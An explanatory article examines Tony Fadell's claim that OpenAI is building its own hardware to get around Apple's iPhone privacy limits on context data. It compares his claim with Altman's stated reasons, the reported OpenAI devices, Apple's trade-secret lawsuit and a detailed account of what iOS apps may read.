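# Tony Fadell's claim that OpenAI needs its own device to collect real-world data

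## What Tony Fadell said about OpenAI and the iPhone

Tony Fadell is an American engineer and investor who led the development of the iPod at Apple and helped create the iPhone. In November 2026 he told the business magazine Fortune that OpenAI must make its own hardware because Apple's privacy rules keep OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, from collecting information about a user's surroundings through the iPhone. OpenAI had by then bought a start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, but had not announced the design, features or sale date of a first product from Ive's team.

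### The interview

Fadell spoke to Jim Edwards, Fortune's executive editor for global news, at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Edwards's *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* (2026) appeared on 26 November. Much of the short article is direct quotation from Fadell. However, Edwards's opening sentence paraphrases him when it links the missing data to the choice of Ive.

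The first version of Fortune's article ended with a note that Fortune had asked OpenAI for comment, and OpenAI seems to have replied soon afterwards. Two days later, the Chinese technology site IT之家 retold the article in *“iPod之父”：OpenAI曾邀乔纳森·艾维打造实体AI设备，因为苹果永远不会提供数据* (2026), which adds that an OpenAI spokesperson responded with a YouTube video. In the video, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a different reason for building hardware, which is that today's computers and phones were designed for human users and not for AI. The Chinese financial news agency 财联社 reports the same explanation in *“iPod之父”：OpenAI打造AI硬件意在突破苹果数据限制* (2026), which went online about four hours after Fortune's article and was last changed the following morning, Beijing time. Fortune therefore very probably added OpenAI's response to its article within a day.

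### The purchase of io

OpenAI announced on 21 May 2025 that it was buying Ive's company, io, for about $6.5 billion. Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*, described the deal as the biggest acquisition by OpenAI, which investors then valued at $300 billion. Ive and his team would join OpenAI and lead its creative and design work. The deal closed in July 2025, according to 财联社.

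Altman said in the announcement video that Ive had already given him a prototype to take home, and that he had been living with it. Ive said he wanted something new because the products that connect people to AI are "decades old". Kopytoff and colleagues quote neither man on sensors, data or Apple's rules. This is only weak evidence against Fadell's claim, since an announcement video is advertising and a company can leave out a motive for many reasons.

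### Context data, apps and edge computing

Context data is information about a person's surroundings and circumstances that an assistant can use in addition to their question. Suppose someone asks, "Should I leave now?" From the question alone, the assistant can do little but ask where they are going. If it also has their location, their walking pace and a 3 p.m. dentist's appointment from their calendar, it can tell them when to leave.

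The location and walking pace in this example are physical context, which comes from sensors and also includes sound, images and temperature. The calendar entry is digital context, meaning data that a phone or an account already stores or shows, such as messages, notifications and whatever is on the screen. The difference matters for Fadell's argument because a new gadget can gather physical context with its own sensors but can't get a calendar entry through a microphone or camera. Fadell lists GPS, microphones, speakers, cameras and temperature as things OpenAI has to "recreate". All of them provide physical context except the speakers, which are for output.

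On an iPhone, ChatGPT is an ordinary third-party app. The user downloads it from Apple's App Store, and it runs under iOS, Apple's operating system. The app sends the user's text, speech or pictures to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs, and displays the replies. Before the app can use the microphone, the camera or the phone's location, iOS must ask the user for permission. Each permission covers one app and one kind of data or sensor.

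Edge computing means running a model on the user's own device instead of on a company's servers. Edwards explains that this is attractive because the processor in a laptop or phone can handle many simple requests without an array of servers. The device also does not have to wait for a network to produce an answer, and the data it uses can stay on the device.

### The five claims

What Fadell told Fortune divides into five claims.

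1. Apple keeps context data from ChatGPT. OpenAI has to build products "because they cannot get contextual information out of the phone".
2. More context gives better and quicker answers. "The more context that you have for AI, the better the answers", as Fadell put it.
3. OpenAI wants edge computing and Apple will not give it the access. "They also want to move processing to the edge", Fadell said, but they lack the access to do it.
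4. OpenAI will therefore make a companion device, a gadget that works alongside a phone. It will be "basically a stripped-out smartphone without a screen on it", full of sensors, and it will send its data through the user's phone.
5. This is why Altman turned to Ive. The purpose of the hardware is "to get around all the restrictions" that Apple imposes for the sake of privacy.

In Lisbon, Fadell stated as fact, without qualification, that Apple "will not allow you to get that out of the phone". He said the same of the home, where in his view Apple's products hold all the context and Apple will not share it. On other occasions he has described the obstacle differently. In a January 2026 interview with a technology podcast, Newcomer's *Tony Fadell Unfiltered on Apple, OpenAI & the Next Big Device*, he said he expected OpenAI to make a pen or glasses to skip the permissions an iPhone app must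 request, according to the Apple news site AppleInsider. The user would connect one gadget, much as they connect headphones, and from then on it would be "just sucking up all of your context".

Fadell went into more detail at MIT Future Fest, a technology festival that ran from 30 September to 4 October 2026. According to *iPod之父：为什么我认为苹果依然会引领AI硬件时代？* (2026), an account on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网 based on TechCrunch's coverage, he said that companies such as Meta and OpenAI cannot reach the phone's sensors. He then described an app that asks for video, then audio, then GPS. The user agrees each time, until the requests number twenty or more and go far beyond what the user meant to allow. In that example, the companies can reach the sensors as long as the user keeps agreeing. If Apple bans access, OpenAI can get the data only through its own sensors, but if the problem is only the number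 of requests, a separate device mainly gives OpenAI an easier way to ask.

"The more context, the better the answers" is also a factual claim. Fadell set no limit on it, did not distinguish useful context from irrelevant context, and gave Fortune no experiment or example to support it. Even if he is right, the gain might be too small to persuade anyone to buy and charge a second device.

Fadell's remark about edge computing combines an inference about OpenAI's plans, that it wants to move processing onto devices, with a claim about what Apple permits, that OpenAI lacks access. Edwards, writing in his own voice, is more careful about access and says only that it "might be difficult" for OpenAI to persuade Apple. Fadell's reasoning also has a gap. The companion device he describes sends its data over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to the phone, which passes it to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks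 for the user) running in the cloud or "maybe in an app on your phone". Cloud processing is the opposite of edge computing, and an iPhone app would still be subject to Apple's rules. A stripped-out smartphone would have a processor and could do part of the work itself, but Fadell did not say that it would.

The companion device is a guess about a product, and Edwards presents Fadell's list of possible forms as speculation. The guess has also changed. In January it was a pen or glasses, while in November Fadell listed a phone, a pendant, a pen and a speaker as things "you've heard" that OpenAI will make, which suggests that he was repeating press reports. A phone does not fit his description, since it would presumably have a screen and would not need another phone to reach the network. Although Fadell predicted a companion device, iClarified, another Apple news site, reported that he thought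 the smartphone was better for showing results and doubted that anyone would carry an extra gadget with no screen for jobs the phone handles well. He was more favorable to gadgets that add to the phone. AppleInsider summarized his central point in January as being that a pin, a ring or earphones with cameras can work while the phone stays in a pocket.

Fadell's explanation of why Altman turned to Ive is an inference about motive. He told Fortune "That's why" without naming a source. Altman's own account is different, and so is one Fortune published four months earlier. *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (Herrera, 2026) presented the gadgets as a bet on gaining an edge over rival AI companies. These motives are compatible, but Apple's rules could be as strict as Fadell says without being the reason OpenAI bought io.

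### What Fadell knows and what he owns

Fadell has worked in technology for more than thirty years. IEEE Spectrum traces his career from the start-up General Magic to the iPod and the iPhone, then to Nest and investing. RFID世界网 credits him with leading work on the hardware, firmware and accessories of the first three iPhones. After leaving Apple, he founded Nest, which made a smart thermostat. Google bought Nest in 2014, and a headline on Fortune's *Tony Fadell* page dates his resignation to June 2016. He now runs Build Collective, which invests in start-ups. This background equips him well to judge what sensors a small device can hold and why a phone maker guards access to them.

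Fadell worked with Ive at Apple, but that does not give him first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's decisions. In the Fortune interview, he did not say or suggest that he had discussed the device with Ive or Altman. He left Apple in 2008, the year the App Store opened, and AppleInsider says he does not know what the company is doing now. He does have recent first-hand experience with start-ups that tried to sell AI gadgets before OpenAI. He met Humane, which made a wearable pin, and Rabbit, which made a small handheld assistant called the R1, and thought little of either. At MIT he said he had turned down requests for help from such companies because he thought their products met no real need.

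Some of Fadell's business interests are related to this subject. A week before the Fortune article, *Tony Fadell chairs AI fabric startup Smartex* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had become chair of a company whose AI cameras inspect fabric for defects. Smartex sells to the textile trade and does not compete with OpenAI or Apple, but its business depends on the idea that AI becomes more useful once it has sensors. Fadell also appears to be an investor in the phone maker Nothing, according to 9to5Mac's *Tony Fadell Archives*. Such a stake would matter more, since Nothing competes with the iPhone and would compete with any phone from OpenAI. He also sits on many boards and advises the chief executives of other firms on technology, a role he calls "shadow CEO".

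Fadell also has an interest in Apple. On the January podcast, he described what he would do as its chief executive, and AppleInsider noted that his name had come up as a possible successor to Tim Cook, "although possibly only by himself". This is a reason to treat him as a participant in the industry with a theory to promote, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about OpenAI. Edwards names Build Collective but does not discuss its holdings.

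### The July column on AI assistants

In July 2026 Fadell published a column on CNET about the choice of an AI assistant, which 9to5Mac's *Our choice of AI assistant really matters, says Tony Fadell* quotes at length. He argues that the iPhone lasted because Apple understood how it would change people's behaviour, and that the same understanding will decide which assistant wins. His central idea is what he calls the "Federation of Devices". A phone has its owner's location, a watch has their heart rate, a laptop has their calendar, and glasses can register whom they are talking to. Each signal is useful alone, but an assistant that combines them gets a much fuller picture of the owner. No single cloud service can assemble that picture, Fadell writes, so whoever controls the devices has the foundation for the most trusted and most valuable assistant. He also warns that an assistant that is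 always available and never judges may be "too powerful and addictive".

The column and the interview agree that context makes an assistant valuable and that context comes from devices. The column is more pessimistic about OpenAI's prospects. A single companion device could supply location and sound, but OpenAI would still lack the rest of a federation of devices, such as a watch and a laptop. 9to5Mac reads the column as an argument that Apple is among the companies best placed to win. Fadell went further at MIT, saying Apple was the only company he could think of that people would trust with such an assistant, though he thought it still lacked some of the AI technology. He also said that a successful agent will have to run on the device itself, for security. The privacy policy that blocks OpenAI in the Fortune interview was therefore Apple's great advantage in his MIT remarks a few weeks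 earlier.

Most of this theory is older than the interview. At an Insight Partners conference in October 2025, Fadell predicted that many sensor-rich devices would arrive to give AI its context and that computing would move from the cloud to the edge, according to the investment firm's summary of his talk. In a February 2026 clip, Newcomer's *Why Don't We All Have Personal AI Assistants Yet?* (2026), he said he expected a federation of edge devices working with the cloud, and thought the always-on conversational assistant was still far away. This consistency suggests that in Lisbon he was applying a settled view of AI hardware to OpenAI rather than passing on something he had learned about the company.

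Fadell's claims about access to data and processing can be checked against Apple's technical rules, and controlled experiments can test whether more context improves answers. Engineering calculations and the record of earlier gadgets provide evidence about the companion device. OpenAI's own statements and court papers are the sources for why Altman turned to Ive.

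## Why OpenAI says it is building hardware, and what it is reported to be making

In the video that OpenAI's spokesperson sent to Fortune, Altman calls the laptop and the iPhone some of the greatest creations in the history of technology, but he complains that an AI has to use them the way a person does. In IT之家's translation, he says that a computer spends a lot of resources drawing an interface for people, and that the AI then reads the screen instead of taking the data directly, which he finds somewhat absurd. In the quoted passage, he does not mention sensors, privacy or any refusal by Apple.

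### Altman's argument about screens

Suppose an AI agent has to book a table at a restaurant. The restaurant's computer stores the free times as a few lines of text. The website turns them into a page with a calendar and buttons, and the agent gets a picture of that page. It has to work out what each part of the picture means, click on something and wait for the next picture. Each step takes computing power and gives the agent another chance to misread the page. With direct access to the restaurant's data, the agent could request the list of free times and send back its choice.

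Both Chinese reports present Altman's remarks as a denial of Fadell's theory. IT之家 writes that Apple's privacy policy was not the starting point for OpenAI's hardware, while 财联社 writes that it was not the main motive, so it could still have been a lesser one. The words IT之家 quotes from Altman fit either version, because he gives a different reason without rejecting Fadell's.

Altman gave this reason before Fadell made his claim. In mid-2025, soon after the io purchase, he said that current computers "were designed for a world without AI", according to Windows Central. In a May 2026 video on X, he called the iPhone the greatest piece of consumer hardware ever made but said that Apple had not designed it for AI, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman calls iPhone ‘greatest hardware ever’* (2026).

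However, the argument does not by itself justify a gadget full of sensors. A restaurant's web pages are laid out for people whichever device loads them, so websites and apps would need to offer their data in a form that agents can request, which is mostly a software change. Altman seems to expect such a change, since *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) lists among the topics of an October interview the idea that personal agents will replace web forms and mobile apps.

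New hardware would help more if OpenAI also controlled the operating system, because its agent could then read the user's messages and calendar without going through the screen. A phone made by OpenAI could work like this, but a speaker or a pendant would still depend on the user's existing phone or online accounts for such data. Altman and Fadell both complain that an AI cannot get at data a device already has, though Fadell mainly means physical context from sensors, while Altman, at least in this passage, means digital context and other data behind the screen.

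### What Altman has said about context

Altman also wants AI to have physical context. 华尔街见闻's *Altman：手机和电脑根本不是为AI设计的，我们要造全新硬件*, a short undated summary on a Chinese financial news site, describes a video in which he makes the same argument about laptops and iPhones. It may be the video that OpenAI's spokesperson sent. According to the summary, he says graphical interfaces limit both an AI's grasp of real-world situations and its access to data. He says future hardware should be more fully aware of the user's context, protect privacy, and help without waiting for a request. A proactive assistant, which decides for itself when to speak or act, needs context more than an ordinary chatbot does because it can't rely on a question to learn what the user wants.

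If this is the same video, OpenAI answered Fadell with an interview that supports part of his theory. Altman's statements support that part even if it is a different video. In November 2025, a year before Fadell spoke to Fortune, Altman said on stage with Ive that the device would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life", as Herrera reports. He added that users would come to trust it over time. In the May 2026 video, he suggested that AI might need hardware that follows ongoing conversations, remembers earlier ones and learns the user's preferences.

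Fadell is right that OpenAI wants a device that collects context, since Altman has said so himself. Fadell's explanation of why is disputed. Altman does not say in any of these remarks that OpenAI turned to hardware because Apple refused to provide the data.

Altman was more specific about the context he has in mind in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a summary on a Chinese business site, reports him as saying that AI products are now limited mainly because the AI has too little useful context. He expects future agents to understand tens of thousands of pages of it and to help with decisions as they arise. He also uses his own working day to show how slowly habits change. He has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, yet he still opens his emails one by one, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list by hand, according to the transcript in 凤凰网's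 *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026).

Pages, emails and to-do lists are digital context, which a new device's sensors are poorly suited to collect. To get this data, OpenAI needs users to connect an email account or a company's files, which it can ask them to do without making hardware. The Senra interview therefore supports Fadell's premise that context is scarce and valuable, but gives little support to his claim that OpenAI needs its own device to collect it.

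In the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI had dropped some good products, including the video generator Sora and the web browser Atlas, to concentrate its staff and computing power. It kept the hardware project, which Herrera says had more than 400 employees in July 2026. A browser can provide digital context by showing an assistant what its user is reading, so dropping Atlas is weak evidence that OpenAI does not put collecting context above all its other aims. However, the company may have planned to get the same data through another product.

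### Screens, distraction and camera glasses

Some of the reasons Altman and Ive give are about design. According to The Star's *Sam Altman hints at the radical design choices behind OpenAI’s upcoming devices* (2025), Altman said in December 2025 that a screen would tie the device to the way graphical interfaces have worked for decades and that a keyboard would slow people down. He thought it would be "very odd" if existing devices were the best fit for AI.

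Fortune (2025) described the planned product as a sort of anti-iPhone, meant to avoid the constant interruptions of modern devices. MacRumors' *Jony Ive and Sam Altman Discuss AI Device That's Playful* (2025) compares it to a peaceful cabin by a lake. Ive has expressed regret about the iPhone's unintended consequences. His friend Clive Grinyer, who worked with him before Ive joined Apple, told Fortune that Ive feels some responsibility for what followed the phone.

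A device can be calm and also collect a lot of context. For example, an assistant that knows its user is in a meeting can hold a message until the meeting ends. But the designers' wish for calm explains why a company that wants sensor data would remove the screen, while Fadell's theory explains only the sensors.

In an interview published on 1 September 2026 as Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, the journalist Alex Heath told Altman that a computer that is always listening sounded helpful "but also a privacy nightmare". According to Tom's Guide's *I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera*, Altman accepted the concern and said OpenAI would present new privacy controls and technology closer to the launch. His answer bears on Fadell's claim that the hardware is meant to get around Apple's restrictions, because OpenAI would set many of the rules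 on its own device that Apple sets on the iPhone. Altman has promised that there will be rules but has not yet said what they are.

In the same interview he said he found it "very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light", meaning smart glasses. In July 2025, when reporters asked whether his thick white sunglasses were smart glasses, he told them he did not like such things. UploadVR's *OpenAI Reportedly Considering Making ChatGPT Glasses* mentions that exchange in its coverage of a report that OpenAI was considering glasses anyway. His dislike makes the glasses that Fadell thought possible in January 2026 less likely, but does not rule them out.

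TechRadar's *Sam Altman says camera-equipped smart glasses make him ‘very uncomfortable’* interprets Altman's remark as ruling out a camera pointed at everyone. That is probably too strong, since the most detailed press reports describe OpenAI's device as a speaker with a camera. Altman objected to talking to someone who has a camera on their face. A camera on a kitchen shelf can also record visitors, but its owner does not carry it into other people's homes.

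Altman told Heath that OpenAI was planning "a small handful of form factors", one each for the table, the pocket and the body. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also spoke of a "family of devices" in July 2026. We therefore can't judge Fadell's prediction by a single product. If OpenAI released a speaker in 2027, for example, he could still be right about a pendant that it might sell later.

Fadell's remark about edge computing has less support in Altman's public statements. In October 2026, Altman told an interviewer that it made no sense for people to run their own models on their home computers, according to *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026). OpenAI could oppose independent home models and still put a small model of its own on a device it sells, so Altman's remark does not directly contradict Fadell. Herrera notes that technology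 companies in general are trying to make AI run mostly on the device. Even so, Altman's remark suggests that he thinks most of the computing belongs in the cloud.

### Control over customers as a rival explanation

In late 2024, some months before the io purchase, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal strategy paper, *ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy*, which became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google over internet search. What staff write to one another before anyone asks is usually the best evidence of a company's motives. The paper sets out a plan to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that knows its user and can help with almost any task a capable person could do at a computer.

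The paper supports part of Fadell's account. It says that people reach ChatGPT through a website and phone and desktop apps, and that ChatGPT should help them at home, at work and on the move. An assistant that did this would need a lot of context. But the paper's complaint about Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta concerns distribution. It says these companies can push their own assistants on the devices and services they control, and argues that users should be able to choose ChatGPT as their default.

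Herrera adds that OpenAI no longer has an undisputed lead in language models. In Herrera's account, hardware would give people a reason to keep using OpenAI's models even if a rival's were as good, and would ensure that no competitor could cut OpenAI off from its users. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fortune that OpenAI is "being forced to build hardware" because hardware gives it more control over the user experience. Fadell also thinks OpenAI has little choice, but he attributes this to its need for data rather than control.

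If OpenAI only wanted data, it would have little reason left to build a device if Apple offered ChatGPT every sensor reading that a user agreed to share. If it wanted control, it would carry on, because Apple could still withdraw the access, favor its own assistant or change the terms. Apple has made no such offer, so this is untested. But the strategy paper and the size of the investment in a hardware team fit the control explanation at least as well as Fadell's, and the investment suggests that OpenAI wanted more than sensor data.

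Fortune also gives Fadell some support, citing limitations in mobile operating systems as one reason technology companies are looking for new ways to package consumer AI. It does not specify the limitations, which could include Apple's privacy rules, its control of defaults or both.

Altman's public statements are good evidence of what OpenAI wants people to believe about the device. They are also fairly good evidence of what it is trying to build, since a company that promises awareness of a user's whole life will disappoint customers if it sells them something else. They are much weaker evidence about which motive came first, so they cannot settle the matter. As with the announcement video, Altman's silence about Apple's rules counts only slightly against Fadell, because OpenAI will have to persuade people to put the device in their homes and would not advertise a plan to get around privacy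 rules. The silence does not support Fadell either, since a company with no such plan would be equally silent.

### What is known about the devices

The most reliable information comes from a trademark case, because OpenAI executives gave it under penalty of perjury. iyO, a start-up that makes a computer worn in the ear, sued OpenAI and IO Products in June 2025 over the similarity of their names. Tang Tan, a co-founder of io who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told the court that the prototype Altman had praised in the announcement video was neither an in-ear device nor a wearable and was at least a year away from sale. In February 2026 another OpenAI executive, Peter Welinder, told the court that the company would not use the name io and would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

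Tan had an incentive to stress the differences from iyO's product, but he would have taken a serious risk by making a false statement. His description covers only one prototype from mid-2025, so it does not contradict Altman's later remark that something in the range "belongs on your body", which may refer to a different device.

Press reports about the device rely on anonymous sources. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's first device is a smart speaker with no screen. It has a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. The device would use ChatGPT to answer questions and seem "human-like", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*. Herrera adds that the moving parts are meant to imitate human behavior and that the speaker is supposed to be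 an active companion. Both descriptions suggest a proactive assistant. Press estimates of the price go up to $400.

The speaker is the most likely first product because it fits both Tan's statement that the prototype was not a wearable and Altman's phrase "something that belongs on a table". A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told Fortune in July that the company had settled the design of the first device and was working on others. OpenAI has not confirmed that the first device is a speaker, and it could still change its plans.

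The evidence for a phone is weaker. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows the suppliers of Apple and other electronics companies, said in May 2026 that OpenAI was speeding up work on an AI phone, according to 财联社. He gave the first half of 2027 as the earliest date. Herrera reports that Kuo described a phone on which AI agents would replace apps. Supplier forecasts can reveal that a company is exploring a product, but companies often cancel or delay such products before the public hears of them.

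Older rumors are the least reliable. In November 2025 MacRumors listed several that had circulated since the io purchase:

- an AI phone without a screen
- a "third core device" to go with a MacBook and an iPhone, for the pocket or the desk
- a gadget the size of an iPod Shuffle, worn around the neck
- a pocket-sized device that uses microphones and cameras to understand its surroundings

Fadell's companion device closely resembles the devices on this list, and his "stripped-out smartphone without a screen" nearly matches the first item. Since he was probably drawing on press reports, his description is not independent confirmation of the rumors.

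### Fadell's sketch and the reported products

The table compares Fadell's description with the two products that have the most specific reporting. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from the type of product.

| | Fadell's companion device | Reported speaker | Phone forecast by Kuo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | None | None | Probably |
| Sensors | GPS, microphones, cameras, temperature and others | Camera, and probably microphones | Probably the usual phone sensors |
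| Place of use | Wherever the phone goes | Mainly the home | Anywhere |
| Connection | Through the user's phone | Probably home Wi-Fi | Probably its own mobile connection |
| Software | AI agents in the cloud or in a phone app | ChatGPT | AI agents in place of apps |
| Need for another phone | Yes | Probably little after set-up | No |

The speaker matches Fadell's sketch in having no screen and in collecting physical context. It also fits his remark that Apple's products hold the context in people's homes, and he listed a speaker among the possible forms. However, it is not much like a stripped-out smartphone, which would still go everywhere with its owner. A speaker, even one with a battery, would miss most of what happens outside the home. It would also have little use for GPS, and nothing in the reports suggests that it would pass its data through an iPhone. Fadell's theory does not explain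 the moving parts, since they collect no data. They make sense if OpenAI wants people to enjoy the device and grow attached to it.

Each product would have different information for answering the question "Should I leave now?" A speaker in the kitchen could hear the question and perhaps see that the person was still in pajamas, but it would have no record of a 3 p.m. dentist's appointment unless the user had connected a calendar. Fadell's companion device would add the person's location and walking pace, but it would also need a connected calendar. Only the phone could hold all of this on one device and give it to the assistant under rules that OpenAI had written. It would also address Altman's complaint about screens, because an agent built into the operating system could get the data directly.

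A phone would avoid Apple's restrictions most completely, but it would also be the hardest device to sell because it would have to replace the iPhone rather than work alongside it. If OpenAI does release one, Fadell will have been right that the company needs its own hardware but wrong about the companion device. The speaker would be a more modest step, giving OpenAI a view of the home and a direct connection to its customers without asking them to give up their phones.

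### Apple's lawsuit

In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tang Tan and another former Apple employee, Chang Liu, over trade secrets. Herrera reports that Apple accuses two former employees who now work at OpenAI of taking confidential information about its suppliers and contractors, unreleased hardware and technical specifications. Apple also says that more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. Ive is not a defendant. OpenAI replied that it knew of no evidence that the allegations had merit and that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. In October it promised not to use the disputed material.

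The allegations concern how OpenAI is building its hardware, not its reasons for doing so, but they could still affect the product. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, an intellectual property professor at Cardozo School of Law, told Fortune that the suit was more likely to slow and reshape the project than to end it. OpenAI might have to isolate files or employees, repeat engineering work, abandon a manufacturing process or replace a supplier. These changes would take longer now that the company has settled the design than they would have a year earlier.

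The suit also makes Apple less likely to share more of the iPhone's data with OpenAI, so the restrictions Fadell describes may matter more to OpenAI now than when it bought io. OpenAI's timetable leaves some room for delay. Altman and Ive said in November 2025 that the device would come out in less than two years, so by late 2027, and Welinder's statement to the court rules out a release before March 2027. When Heath asked in September 2026, Altman said only that the first consumer device would arrive "soonish".

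## What an iPhone app is allowed to read

With the user's permission, Google Maps reads an iPhone's location and sends it to Google, and ChatGPT can likewise send it to OpenAI. This is an exception to Fadell's first claim, that Apple will not let context data out of the phone. The claim is closer to the truth for an assistant that listens or watches all day, and for some digital context, such as text messages, which iOS keeps from other companies' apps even if the user wants to share it.

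iOS blocks apps from some kinds of access. Apple's staff also review each app before it enters the App Store, and they can reject it for doing something that iOS technically allows. They apply Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, which Apple last revised on 16 October 2026. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) lists seven edits, on subjects such as promotional images, purchase links and hidden features. None of them changes the rules on recording, permission or sharing personal data.

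### How iOS separates apps

iOS runs every third-party app in a sandbox, which means that the app can use its own files but not those of other apps. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each app gets its own folder, in a location that iOS picks at random during installation. An app that needs anything from outside its folder has to request it through a service that Apple provides.

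Suppose ChatGPT needs to look up the time of a dentist's appointment. It sends a request to the calendar service in iOS, since it can't open the calendar's database directly. The service checks whether the user has allowed ChatGPT to read the calendar. If ChatGPT has never requested access before, iOS shows a dialog with the app's name and a sentence from OpenAI explaining why it needs the data. If the user agrees, iOS returns the events. iOS saves the user's choice, which the user can change later in Settings. Some services also require an entitlement, a digitally signed label inside the app. An app can't alter its own entitlements, so it can't give itself more access after installation.

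Apple's *Protecting app access to user data* lists kinds of data that apps need the user's permission to access. On the iPhone, these include calendars, contacts, photos, the camera, the microphone, home accessories, motion and health. The list doesn't include text messages or other apps' notifications, because iOS has no dialog for granting access to them. A user who wants ChatGPT to read all their messages therefore has no way to allow it.

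iOS also controls when an app can run. It normally suspends an app soon after the user leaves it, and a suspended app can't read anything. Apple provides a few ways to keep working in the background, for purposes such as playing audio, following a route or handling an internet call, and the guidelines forbid developers to use them for anything else. A developer who kept an assistant awake by playing silence, for example, would be breaking this rule.

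Apps can't operate one another either. At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, engineers explained that an app can offer its actions to the operating system, but only the system can combine actions from several apps. They described this as a deliberate choice for privacy and safety. They also said an app can search only its own content in the index iOS keeps for AI features, not content from other apps, even those by the same developer. Siri, Apple's own assistant, is not limited in this way. In *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple invites developers to make their apps' content and actions available to Siri.

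Apple lets apps read more on the Mac, which shows that the iPhone's limits are not technically necessary. A Mac user can grant an app Full Disk Access, which lets the app read files, mail, messages and browsing history. In autumn 2026 Apple announced extra controls on this setting. Apple said that some developers were using it in ways that could put users at risk and compromise the privacy of people those users wrote to. It also said the danger would grow as AI agents became more capable. The announcement supports Fadell's view that Apple restricts access to protect privacy, and makes it unlikely that Apple will bring anything like Full Disk Access to the iPhone.

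### Fadell's list, item by item

The table covers the five items Fadell named and nine others an assistant might use. "With consent" means the developer must tell the user what the app collects and get their agreement.

| Data | Can an app read it? | Background access | What the user sees | May it go to a company's server? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location (GPS) | Yes, exact or approximate | Yes | Arrow, sometimes a blue bar or pill | With consent |
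| Microphone | Yes | Yes, if recording starts while the app is open | Orange dot | With consent |
| Speaker | Output only, no permission needed | Yes, for playing audio | No indicator | Nothing to send |
| Camera | Yes | No, apart from some video calls | Green dot | With consent |
| Air temperature | No, the phone has no sensor for it | No | Not applicable | Nothing to send |
| Motion | Yes | Limited, but the app can request the past seven days later | No indicator | With consent, not for advertising |
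| Health | Yes, with a separate choice for each type | Limited, and mostly not while the phone is locked | No indicator | With consent, not for advertising |
| Home accessories | Yes, for home automation | Generally no | No indicator | With consent, not for marketing |
| Contacts | Yes, all or selected ones | Whenever iOS lets the app run | No indicator | With consent, not to build a contact database |
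| Calendar | Yes | Whenever iOS lets the app run | No indicator | With consent |
| Text messages | No | No | Not applicable | Only what the user copies or shares |
| Other apps' notifications | No | No | Not applicable | No |
| Screen | Only during a broadcast the user starts | Yes, until the broadcast ends | Red recording indicator | With consent |
| Other apps' data | Only items the user picks or shares | No | File picker or share menu | With consent |

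Apple gives apps more access to location than to any other sensor. According to Apple's *allowsBackgroundLocationUpdates* documentation, an app that starts tracking location while it is on the screen can keep receiving updates after the user leaves the app. iOS keeps the app running and shows a blue bar or pill if needed. A jogging app can use this to record the route of an hour-long run.

Developers report that background tracking sometimes fails. In *iOS 26 — significant location changes & region monitoring*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that a change of location no longer restarted an app the user had forced to close, as it had on iOS 18. Apple's documentation already said that such apps would not be restarted, so Apple may have begun to enforce its own policy. In *Background location deliveries stop after 2-5 minutes on iOS 27*, another developer's app stopped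 receiving location updates within minutes. The cause was unclear but may have been another company's software library. Two reports don't show how common such failures are, but an assistant meant to run all day would depend on background rules that Apple can tighten in any update.

Apple restricts the camera more than the microphone. An app can keep recording sound after the user switches to another app or locks the phone, as long as the recording began with the app open. It generally can't start recording from the background. The camera stops when the user leaves the app, except in some video calls. An iPhone app could therefore record a morning's conversation from a pocket but could not film it. Even if Apple allowed filming, a camera in a pocket would see very little, so a pendant or pair of glasses has an advantage because of where people wear it.

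Motion data is easier to collect than Fadell's claim suggests. iOS records the user's steps and whether they were walking, driving or standing still. An app with permission can request the past seven days of these records, so at 7 p.m. ChatGPT could retrieve data on a walk its user took at 8 a.m., even if the app had been closed all day.

A temperature sensor is the only one on Fadell's list that ChatGPT can't use on an iPhone, because the iPhone has no thermometer for the surrounding air. Its internal sensors measure the phone's own temperature, which apps can read only as one of four rough levels. Apple's guidelines ban apps that claim to measure body temperature using only the phone's sensors. An app can look up the local weather or, with permission, read a thermometer connected to Apple's Home system. A new device with its own thermometer could let an assistant detect that a bedroom was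 cold, which would be useful but is a minor reason to build hardware.

Other apps' notifications are a clearer case of Apple holding data back, because an ordinary iPhone app can't read them. In the European Union, interoperability rules have led Apple to let iPhones forward notifications to other companies' wearables, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sets Privacy Rules for Third-Party Access to Live Activities and Notifications* (2026).

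### Sending personal data to an AI company

Apple added AI to its rules on sharing personal data on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. An app must now clearly disclose where it will share personal data with third parties, including third-party AI, and get the user's explicit permission first. *iOS App Review*, another thread on the developer forum, describes an app that reviewers rejected several times because it seemed to send personal data to an AI service without first asking the user or explaining what it sent and to whom. The developer complained that the rejections continued despite every improvement.

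The rule mainly affects apps that use another company's AI model, such as OpenAI's. OpenAI develops the ChatGPT app and receives the data itself, but the general rules still require it to get the user's permission. Apple would not need either rule if it banned apps from sending personal data to AI companies, so the guidelines contradict Fadell's statement that Apple will not allow the data out of the phone.

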